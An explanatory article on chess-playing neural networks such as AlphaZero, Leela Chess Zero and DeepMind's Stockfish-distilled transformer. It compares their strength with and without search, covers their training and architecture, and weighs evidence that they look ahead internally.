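# Chess networks that play without search, and the evidence that they look ahead internally

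## What search, policy networks and look-ahead are

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. For most of the history of computer chess, engines have chosen moves by search. The program plays out possible continuations, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backward to find the move it judges best. Since 2017, some of the strongest engines have combined search with a neural network that learned from games the engine played against itself. Researchers can turn off the search and play whichever move the network rates highest, and some of these networks still play strong chess. Human players usually explain a sharp move by calculation, which means working out the moves that could follow. Either the network relies on a very large stock of patterns without calculating, or it does some calculation internally between receiving the position and producing its answer.

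### Search and the networks that guide it

Search ordinarily means external search, in which a program outside the network makes the moves, keeps track of the lines and evaluates the positions at their ends. Classical engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips any branch that a line already examined shows to be worse. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Stockfish, the best-known engine of this type, searches about 70 million positions a second, while their own program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, searches about 80 thousand. AlphaZero compensated by concentrating on far fewer lines, which it chose using a neural network.

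That network takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The part of the network called the policy head produces $\mathbf{p}$, a vector that gives a probability for each legal move. The value head produces $v$, a number that predicts the result of the game, from −1 (a loss for the side to move) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Both heads take their input from a shared body, which does most of the computing. "Policy network" and "value network" can mean separate networks or, as here, one network with two outputs.

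### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. The search is almost the same as the one in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its steps.

Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions examined so far. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a prior probability $P(s,a)$ taken from the policy head, and an average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. At each step it follows the move with the largest $Q + U$, where

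$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Take the constant as 1 and suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position. A move with prior 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 5/61, about 0.08. A move with prior 0.01 and no visits gets 0.10. So the policy head decides where the search looks first, but a move it rates as very unlikely still gets its turn eventually, and if the positions behind that move turn out well, its $Q$ rises and the visits pile up.

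When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once. The policy head gives priors for the moves there, and the program averages the value head's estimate into the $Q$ of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts for the moves at the position being searched into a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In training, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count.

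The game ends with a result $z$, and every position from it becomes a training example with two targets: the policy head should reproduce $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the value head should predict $z$. The loss that training reduces is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. If the policy head gave a knight sacrifice 5% and the search then spent 70% of its visits on it, training raises the 5%. The next searches use the new weights, so they start from better priors and values, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this training ran through 44 million games.

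This works only if the search is better than the raw policy. Silver and colleagues, writing on Go, report that the search usually selects much stronger moves, so they call it a "policy improvement operator". *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that the search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough, because it concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimates.

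### The policy as a compressed record of searches

A search works out a good move for one position. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), search algorithms learn nothing that carries over to other positions, while neural networks do generalise. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a very similar loop for the board game Hex, in which the slow tree search is the expert and the fast network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it.

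AlphaZero's chess training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion samples, and the policy target for each came from an 800-simulation search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the network's size as 27.6 million weights. That is too few to store the answers one by one, and stored answers would be little use anyway, since nearly every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. The weights instead encode whatever helps to predict how a search would have divided its visits among the possible moves.

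The policy network might have learned many correlations between board patterns and good moves, or it might have learned a procedure that redoes a little of the search's work for each new position. We can't tell which from the training method alone, because two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute them.

The same reasoning applies to networks that never went through the full loop. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero. That network learned by supervised training on searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so it still imitates search output, though indirectly.

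### Two ways to play without the search, and how to rate them

The simplest way to play without tree search, single-pass play, is to evaluate the position once and take the policy head's top move, $\arg\max_a P(a \mid s)$.

The other way to choose a move is one-step lookup, which scores every legal move and plays the best. Ruoss and colleagues use two forms of it. In the first, the network receives the position and a candidate move and predicts that move's value, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$. In the second, a program makes each legal move in turn and the network evaluates the resulting position, $\hat{V}(s')$. This value is from the point of view of the opponent, who moves next, so the program picks the move with the lowest value. A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so one-step lookup needs about 30 evaluations per move, while single-pass play needs one.

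Evaluating the position after each candidate move is strictly an external search one move deep, though papers tend to call this "searchless" too. The network is given the position after the candidate move, so it has one less move to foresee, which matters for any claim about what goes on inside it. This also tends to be the stronger way to play, as Jenner and colleagues note.

Playing strength comes in Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

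$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, about 0.76. (The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both print this formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would give 0.62. That looks like a slip, since the Go paper itself equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning.)

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 300 points to every player's rating in a pool would leave every prediction within the pool unchanged, so a rating of 2300 has meaning only relative to the opponents who produced it. Ruoss and colleagues warn that ratings from their tournament between engines cannot be compared directly with ratings on Lichess, a free chess website, and that even on Lichess, human and bot ratings may not be comparable because most humans rarely play bots. Silver and colleagues found that self-play made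 AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high until they included matches against human professionals.

### How a square-token transformer reads a board

AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which processes the board roughly as an image. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit into which a language model splits text. Its name, T82-768x15x24h, indicates that it has 768 numbers per square and 15 layers, with 24 attention heads in each layer.

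The input numbers for each square encode which piece, if any, stands there, along with general facts such as castling rights. They also encode which other squares at least one type of piece could reach from that square in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of chess from scratch.

In each layer, attention heads then move information between squares, and a small network processes each square separately. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all, and each square receives information from the others in proportion to those weights. One head might link squares a knight's move apart, and another might link squares along a rank. With 15 layers of 24 heads, the network has 360 heads and computes about 1.5 million attention weights for a single position.

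After the last layer, the policy head computes one score for each pair of source and target squares, using only the numbers held at those two squares. The program discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Information computed at other squares can therefore affect a move's score only if it reaches the move's source or target square by the end of the last layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Leela design that keeps the square tokens and the source-and-target scoring. In both designs, a small extra component in each layer uses the whole board to adjust the attention weights to the position.

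The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the network can calculate. All squares update at the same time within a layer, and a result from layer 9 is available to layer 10 but not to layer 8. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the chain can run through at most 15 rounds of attention, even in a hard position, whereas an external search can keep going. The network still has room to follow several short lines in parallel, because 24 heads operate on 64 squares at once. A layer also does not correspond to a move. The network could need several layers to work through one reply, or a single learned pattern could stand in for a long forced sequence.

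Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth directly by varying the number of layers in their own small transformers, which played by one-step lookup, while holding the number of weights fixed. Networks with two or four layers solved at most about half of a set of chess puzzles, those with eight solved about 80%, and the gains stopped beyond 16. They suggest that the layers may carry out successive steps of an iterative computation like the one in search. The result is consistent with that idea, but also with a network that builds more elaborate pattern detectors out of simpler ones. The deeper networks also had to be narrower to keep the number of weights equal, so the levelling off is weak evidence that extra depth stops helping.

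### A sacrifice, a forced capture and a mate

Jenner and colleagues give an example position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving the rook from d4 to h4. Chess players call this mate in two because White moves twice, but the checkmate is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. Moving the rook to h4 immediately does not win, so the mate becomes available only after the knight move and Black's capture.

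A network in single-pass play puts the knight move first. How might it have got there?

The network might use heuristics, meaning rules that score moves from features of the current board without representing any particular later move. A hemmed-in king and a rook with a clear path along its rank could each raise the score for the sacrifice on g6, because similar sacrifices tended to be chosen on similar boards in the searches the network learned from. Such a network would not represent a rook on h4 after a capture on g6.

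The network might instead use look-ahead, which means representing specific later moves and using them to choose the present one. Some activations in the middle layers would then represent the rook giving mate on h4. Later layers would move this information to the g6 square, which would raise the knight move's score.

One way to distinguish look-ahead from crude heuristics is to change the board slightly. With a white pawn on g4, the rook can no longer get from d4 to h4, and the knight sacrifice probably just loses a knight. A network that relies on a few coarse features would still recommend the sacrifice, while a network that looks ahead would not. But a network could also reject it without looking ahead, if it had learned a finer pattern that includes a clear path along the fourth rank. This network has about 109 million weights, which leaves room for many fine patterns. Good moves on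 altered boards can therefore rule out crude heuristics, but they don't establish that the network looks ahead.

A more telling test leaves the board unchanged and disturbs only the network's activations at h4 partway through its layers. If the network uses the coming rook move, the knight move's score should fall sharply, and disturbing most other squares should matter much less. Even that result would leave some doubt, because a heuristic could also use h4, for instance to register whether Black guards it. The case for look-ahead is stronger if the piece that will land on h4 can be read from the activations, and stronger again if blocking only the information about what the rook would do from there also spoils the network's choice of move.

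A network can look ahead without weighing alternatives. For example, it could recognize a pattern that suggests a sacrifice, then use its later layers to confirm that the sacrifice leads to mate. This would be look-ahead along a single line. For internal search, the network would have to follow at least two lines and choose between them based on the positions they lead to. Evidence of this would be a representation of a line the network ends up rejecting, where changing that representation changes the move it plays.

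## How strong self-play networks are with search switched off

Researchers can measure how much a network depends on search by entering it in the same tournament twice, once with search and once without. If it plays badly without search, a small set of heuristics could explain its moves. The better it plays, the more chess skill training must have built into a single evaluation of the position, and the more there is to explain about the network's internal computation.

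### Results up to 2024

Silver and colleagues made this comparison for Go in 2017. They trained their larger AlphaGo Zero network for about 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. In their final tournament, a player that always chose the network's most probable move reached a rating of 3,055, while the same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points lower would score about one point in 200,000 games. That rate is too low to check by playing, but in practice the raw network would never beat the full program.

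The raw network compares much better with older programs. AlphaGo Fan, which defeated the European champion in 2015, ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. The raw network should score about 37% against it.

In a Go ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a forced sequence that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A long forced sequence may be hard to compress into a network with a fixed number of layers, though Silver and colleagues were describing the whole program, including its search.

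Ruoss and colleagues entered two self-play networks in their tournament, each in three forms, and every pair of players met for 400 games. AlphaZero's network had an Elo rating of 1777 in single-pass play, 1992 with one-step lookup and 2470 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. A newer Leela network, T82, was rated 2292, 2418 and 2858 in the same three forms.

T82's rating fell by 566 Elo without search, so in single-pass play it should score just under 4 points in 100 games against itself with 400 simulations. AlphaZero's rating fell by 693 Elo, which corresponds to about 2 points in 100 games. But T82 without search was only 178 Elo below AlphaZero with search, for an expected 26 points in 100 games, and with one-step lookup it was only 52 Elo below.

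These gaps depend on the opponents. Against bots on Lichess, Leela was rated 2224 with a single pass and 2620 with search. With that gap of 396 points, the raw network would be expected to score about 9 points in 100 games against the version with search. AlphaZero's reported ratings have also changed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists its policy at 1620 and its one-step lookup at 1853, with both figures taken from Ruoss and colleagues, presumably from an earlier version of their paper.

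Sources also disagree about T82's architecture. Ruoss and colleagues call it a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks, and add that the Leela website did not give the exact architecture at the time. Jenner and colleagues treat T82-768x15x24h as a transformer, as do Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. The convolutional label probably comes from the *Best Networks* download page of Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), which lists every network's size under "Filters" and "Blocks". These terms describe convolutional networks, but the page uses them for transformers too. If so, the 2292 rating belongs to the same design that Jenner and colleagues examined for internal representations of future moves.

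### What changed with Leela's transformers

In a convolutional network, each layer lets a square take in information from the squares around it. Daniel Monroe's Lc0 post *Transformer Progress* points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop could cover that diagonal in one move. In a transformer with one token per square, any square can attend to any other in the first layer.

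Attention by itself takes no account of where the tokens are. Transformers for language usually correct this by weakening attention between words that are far apart. Distance is a poor guide on a chessboard, because squares on opposite edges can matter to each other if they are a rook's move apart. Which links matter also changes with the position. Blocked pawns weaken most long-range links, and a knight's-move link matters little once the knights are gone.

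Monroe and colleagues call their solution Geometric Attention Bias. (Leela's programmers call the same module "smolgen".) For each attention head, the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}(s)\right), \qquad B(s) = \sum_{m} c_m(s)\,T_m$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, are computed from the contents of the two squares, so the first term mostly reflects what stands on them. The second term adds the board's geometry through the $T_m$, each a learned 64 × 64 table of links between squares. The whole network shares one set of these tables. The module compresses the entire board into a short vector and uses it to compute the coefficients $c_m(s)$ with which each head combines the tables.

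Monroe and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a white rook on c1. The first term picks out important pieces anywhere on the board, and the second picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they direct attention from the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5. In another head, the tables favour many kinds of piece movement in the opening and mostly king moves in the endgame.

The policy head scores each move by its source and target squares, as the earlier Leela network did. Only promotions need an extra term, because the two squares don't determine which piece the pawn becomes. According to Monroe and colleagues, scoring moves this way makes the network easier to interpret without weakening its play.

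Some of the resulting heads use fairly crude heuristics, even in a network that plays very strong single-pass chess. Lc0 describes one in the tenth layer of its BT4 network that links each square to the enemy pieces able to move there. In one position it links f6 to a knight on d4, which cannot reach f6. Monroe's explanation is that the head separately checks whether some piece of that type can reach the square and whether this particular piece stands a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. Another knight could reach f6, and d4 lies on a diagonal with f6, so the knight on d4 passed both checks.

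Most of the improvement in Leela's single-pass play came after the switch to transformers. Its first transformer, BT1 (August 2022), was 13 points stronger than T78, its best convolutional network. BT2, which added the attention bias and more heads and layers, was 123 points stronger than T78. BT4 (February 2024) was 270 points stronger than T78, with slightly fewer weights and about 60% of the computation per position.

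### The 191-million-parameter Leela-CF

In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues published results for Leela-CF, a network of this design with 191 million weights. They trained it on a fixed set of games that a smaller Leela transformer had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The new network was stronger than the one that had played those games. In early trials, using a convolutional network rather than a transformer to guide the searches made almost no difference. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the search matters far more than which network guides it.

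In the tournament, Leela-CF was rated 2374 in single-pass play and 2466 with one-step lookup. The older convolutional network, Leela-CNN, was rated 2096 and 2168. The 270-million-parameter DeepMind network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays by one-step lookup, had its rating set at 2299 to anchor the scale. Single-pass Leela-CF was stronger than the DeepMind network, though only by a little more than the margins of error, and used about 1/56 of the computation per move.

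| Network | Single-pass play | One-step lookup | With tree search | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| CF-240M | 2347 | 2385 | – | Monroe and Chalmers |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 | 2168 | – | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | – | Monroe and colleagues |

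CF-240M is an earlier transformer with a different position encoding. Across these chess networks, one-step lookup adds 38 to 215 points to single-pass play. AlphaZero had the weakest policy and gained the most, which would make sense if a better policy already captures much of what the next position would reveal. Leela-CNN doesn't fit this pattern, since its policy is also weak but it gained only 72 points. Its two ratings have error margins of 40 and 36 points, so the pattern may not be real.

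To measure what the attention bias contributes, Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks with 2.5 to 4 million weights. The baseline network received only a fixed label for each square. Adding a fixed bias for each horizontal and vertical offset between squares gained 40 Elo over the baseline, and Geometric Attention Bias gained 83. A network with Geometric Attention Bias but only about two-thirds of the weights roughly matched the baseline. The comparison isolates the effect of the encoding well, but it doesn't show how much strength Leela-CF would lose without the bias, because a network fifty times larger might learn the geometry some other way.

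The new design's advantage shrinks when search is on. Leela-CF leads Leela-CNN by 278 points in single-pass play, but by 105 to 112 when both guide a full engine with equal thinking time. The two tests used different opponents and openings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

With search switched on, a network of this kind comes close to the best engine in the world. According to the Lc0 project, a BT4 network scored 43 points out of 100 against Stockfish in the final of Season 26 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, with 17 wins, 52 draws and 31 losses.

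### Training a network to play without its search

All of these networks learned from searches and then had to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues argue that search is a poor training target for such networks for two reasons. First, visit counts favour moves that suit a player who can search again on every later turn. For example, a sacrifice may win only if four exact moves follow. A program with search can expect to find them when the time comes, so it favours the sacrifice. The raw network may miss the third, and would then have done better with a quieter move. Second, the training positions come from games between players with search, and the raw network, being weaker, steers the game into other kinds of position.

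Their remedy was to let the network play itself with no search at all. They started from the same BT4 checkpoint that played in the final against Stockfish. It matches Leela-CF in every dimension Monroe and colleagues report, so they adopted Leela-CF's single-pass rating of 2374 for it. In each position $s$ the program samples a move $a$, reaches the next position $s'$ and computes

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

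where $v$ is the value head's estimate of the expected score for the side to move, from 0 to 1. Suppose the network expects 0.50 before the move and gives the opponent 0.30 after it. Then $A$ is +0.20, and training raises the probability of that move. The value head does its work one move further on, so this training can pass on to the policy some of what one-step lookup would have found during play.

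Without a restraint, the process feeds on itself. Only moves that the network tries can earn credit, so an early favourite gets tried more and more while the alternatives disappear. The usual cure is a bonus for randomness, which spreads probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the network for dropping moves that the original network had considered promising:

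$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A(s,a)\ln p_a\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[D] + c_v\,\mathcal{L}_V, \qquad D = \sum_a b_a \ln\frac{b_a}{p_a}$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to move $a$, and $b_a$ is the probability that the original network gives it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the last term trains the value head. The penalty $D$ is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Language-model fine-tuning usually uses the reverse divergence, which swaps the two policies.

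The order matters because the two penalties treat unlikely moves differently. Suppose the original network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the new policy shifts to 99% and 1%, the forward penalty is 1.18 and the reverse penalty is 0.46. If it shifts further, to 99.99% and 0.01%, the forward penalty rises to 3.01 but the reverse penalty only to 0.51. The forward penalty helps keep the second move likely enough to be played, so a later game can still show that it is the better one.

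Miłosz and colleagues also made the sampling depend on how uncertain the value head's prediction of the result was. The program tries a variety of moves when the result is unclear, but nearly always plays its highest-rated move when the result is decided, so it doesn't waste games by missing a simple mate.

Training used 2,000 steps and about two million positions. Single-pass accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 Lichess puzzles, and from 60.0% to 62.7% on a set of especially hard puzzles. Mate-in-four accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed roughly level, with the rating up 12 points, or 17 in a variant without the adjustable sampling, each with a margin of about 8. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the 17 is inflated because it is the best of many configurations, and that they trained each version only once. The version trained with the reverse penalty was rated equally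 well.

The original network solved 99.9% of forced mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A solution counts only if every move by the attacking side preserves the mate, so part of the decline comes from having more moves to get right. Dividing each figure by the one before it roughly corrects for this. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, and likewise for shorter mates, the network finds the first move about 99% of the time for mates in two, 94% for three, 83% for four and 75% for five. By this estimate, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets more distant, but the network usually finds it after one evaluation even when mate is nine moves away, counting both sides.

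The fine-tuned network solved more puzzles mostly by promoting moves that the original network had already ranked highly. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, and fine-tuning corrected 29% of these. It corrected about 11% of the cases where the right move ranked third, and none of the 186 where it ranked sixth or lower. In a smaller Leela network, the final layer sometimes demotes a winning move that earlier layers had preferred, and Miłosz and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly undoes this. They also examined six of the corrected positions. In five of them, the original value head already scored the position after the winning move well above the position after the move the network had chosen. The original network could therefore often recognize the better move once it had been played, even though its policy did not choose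 it. The results give little sign that the network learned to calculate further ahead.

### Puzzle skill and playing strength come apart

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a control version directly on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps, after removing the test puzzles from its training set. It was by far the best puzzle solver in the study, solving 96.8% of puzzles overall and 68.0% of the hard set, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

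Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of training positions. Every puzzle contains a decisive tactic, while most positions in a game don't. Training only on puzzles does nothing to preserve a network's judgement in quiet positions, and the network may start to play for combinations that don't exist. The paper reports only the results of the games, so it is unclear whether the network loses through unsound sacrifices or aimless play.

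Puzzle-solving and playing strength also diverged in self-play, though less sharply. The network trained with the ordinary randomness bonus and the adjustable sampling solved 94.9% of the puzzles, matching the best of the other networks, but gained no playing strength.

Older results show the same pattern. Monroe and Chalmers tested a transformer with 6 million weights, which reached a rating of 2105 in single-pass play and solved 65.3% of the puzzles. DeepMind's 9-million-weight network, playing by one-step lookup, had a lower rating of 2007 but solved 85.5%. One-step lookup explains part of the difference in puzzle scores, since it helps most when one move is decisive. Lc0 estimates that networks perform about 150 Elo better on puzzles with one-step lookup than in single-pass play.

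This limits what experiments on the networks' internals can explain. Those experiments rely almost entirely on tactical puzzles, where only one line of play works, because future moves are easy to identify in such positions. A mechanism that solves puzzles may contribute to a rating of 2300 or 2400, but the puzzle-trained control solves puzzles better and plays much worse. Judgement in quiet positions must therefore account for much of the networks' single-pass strength, and it may work quite differently from puzzle solving.

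### Trading training for search

A better-trained network may need less search to reach the same level. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style players on boards of several sizes and found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so every doubling adds about the same number of points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds that the gain per doubling is the same for all the board sizes.

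Jones suggests a simple explanation for why this might happen, in which each player has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and whoever has the better strategy wins. If that were exactly right, a player with twice its opponent's compute would win two games out of three, an advantage of about 120 Elo.

More search at play time also raised the rating, and Jones found a simple rule for how much play-time compute replaces a given amount of training compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in a reanalysis of the data that the two effects can be separated because every training search had 64 nodes and only the play-time search varied in size. Jones had expected the same gain to take much less compute at play time than in training, and was surprised at how easily one substituted for the other. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the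 board, while training has to improve the network's answers across all the positions that might arise.

Hex has very simple rules, and Jones leaves open whether other games behave the same way. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, for network size as well as compute. If its curves extend to larger games, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. This is a long extrapolation from small games and a simpler type of network.

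AlphaZero's policy rating of 1777 may understate how well a network can play without search, because its network was designed for use with search. A program that evaluates hundreds or thousands of positions before each move needs a fast network, so DeepMind had good reason to keep this one small. A network designed to choose each move in a single pass could be much larger.

AlphaZero with 400 simulations had a rating of 2470. One evaluation by its network takes 1.77 billion arithmetic operations, according to Monroe and Chalmers, so 400 take about 710 billion. Leela-CF in single-pass play has a rating of 2374 and uses 7.6 billion. The two ratings come from different scales, but the same DeepMind network is rated 2299 on both, so they are at least loosely comparable. On these figures, Leela-CF comes within about 100 points of AlphaZero with search, using roughly one-ninetieth of the computation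 per move. Extra training cannot explain all of that saving, because Leela-CF also has a better architecture and learned from stronger searches than AlphaZero ever ran.

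## Chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations, and the dispute over "grandmaster level"

AlphaZero and Leela learned from searches guided by their own earlier networks. Another way to train a chess network is distillation, in which a strong engine scores many positions and the network learns to predict the scores. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Stockfish 16. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, has become the usual benchmark for play without search. The first version of their paper, "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", appeared in February 2024. Critics soon questioned the word "grandmaster", and "without search" also needs some qualification.

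### The ChessBench data

Ruoss and colleagues extracted the positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess in February 2023. After they removed duplicates, about 530 million positions remained. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They did not train the network on the moves the players had chosen or the results of the games. They released the data as ChessBench.

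Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score $c$ into a win percentage with a formula from Lichess:

$$w = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes a win probability of 59%, three pawns 75%, and ten pawns 97.5%. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all forced mates as 100%.

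They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. In a level position, one bin covers a difference of eight or nine centipawns, so the network can distinguish small advantages. The top bin covers every advantage of about 13 pawns or more and every forced mate, whether it takes two moves or twenty. This causes problems in won games, as described below.

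An ordinary classification loss would penalise the network as much for missing the right bin by one place as for missing it by fifty. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues spread each training label over neighbouring bins in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin. If Stockfish's value falls in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about half of the label's weight and the bins on either side get about 23% each.

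### From predicted values to a move

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three targets. A move-value network takes a position and a candidate move and predicts the move's bin. A position-value network predicts the bin for the position alone. A best-move network predicts Stockfish's top choice out of 1,968 possible moves, so it can play in a single pass, while the other two have to score each legal move and pick the best.

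The 270-million-weight network predicts move values. For each legal move $a$ in position $s$, the program averages the bins' values $z_i$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i z_i\,P(z_i \mid s,a)$$

It plays the move with the highest average. Here is a made-up example with four bins instead of 128, using the middle of each bin as its value.

| Move | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% | Average |
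|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 57.5% |
| Pawn capture | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 45.0% |
| Sacrifice | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 61.3% |

The program plays the sacrifice. Stockfish would give the sacrifice a single value, so the split between the outer bins measures the network's uncertainty about that value. The network assigns a 35% chance that Stockfish would rate the move a blunder, and the program cannot check. If the network's confidence in the sacrifice fell from 65% to 58%, the average would drop to 56% and the program would choose the quiet move.

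The network receives the position as a line of text in FEN, a standard notation that lists the contents of the squares, the side to move, castling rights and some counters. Monroe and colleagues criticise this input for presenting a two-dimensional board as a one-dimensional string. They also say the network uses rotary position encodings, which weaken attention between tokens far apart in the string, such as those for a1 and h8, even though those corners share a diagonal. But Ruoss and colleagues describe their position encodings as learned, and learned encodings don't have this weakening built in. If that description is right, the network could have learned that the two squares share a diagonal, but only from the data.

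### Which choices made it strong

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets on a smaller network of 9 million weights, trained on 1 million games. The network solved 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles when trained on move values, 77.5% when trained on position values and 65.7% when trained on best moves. In games among the three versions, the move-value and position-value networks finished 492 and 257 Elo above the best-move network, respectively.

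Most of the advantage of move values came from having more training data. A million games yield about 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million positions, so the move-value network had about thirty times as much data. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the move-value and position-value networks led the best-move network by about the same margin, 252 and 264 points respectively.

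The best-move network remained far behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its labels carry too little information, because they leave out what Stockfish found about the other moves, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Leela's results fit this idea, since its policy head learns how a search divided its visits among all the moves. Part of the gap may also come from one-step lookup, which the other two networks use and the best-move network doesn't. The ranking of the three targets was different in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which is mainly about a network trained to write out future lines. A transformer trained on move values again came first, but one trained on best moves beat one trained on position values.

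Giving Stockfish 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50 didn't help the small network, whose puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. Removing duplicate positions from the training data mattered much more. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings were repeated often, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

Networks with 7 million weights or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, meaning that they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. They didn't overfit with 100,000 games or more, and accuracy generally rose with the size of both the network and the dataset. In the full training on 10 million games, going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 Elo, and doubling the size from there added another 40.

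### The gap to Stockfish

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| 136 million weights | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| 270 million weights | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s for the position | 2935 | 2940 | – | 100% |

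The largest network is 412 Elo points weaker than the engine it learned from, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. By the Elo formula, it should score 8 or 9 points in 100 games against that engine. Ruoss and colleagues say they don't know whether larger networks would close this gap.

Stockfish, the teacher, played below its best because it searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds. In a position with 30 legal moves, that takes 1.5 seconds. Stockfish is 224 rating points stronger when it searches the whole position for the same 1.5 seconds, because it can quickly drop the bad moves and spend its time on the good ones.

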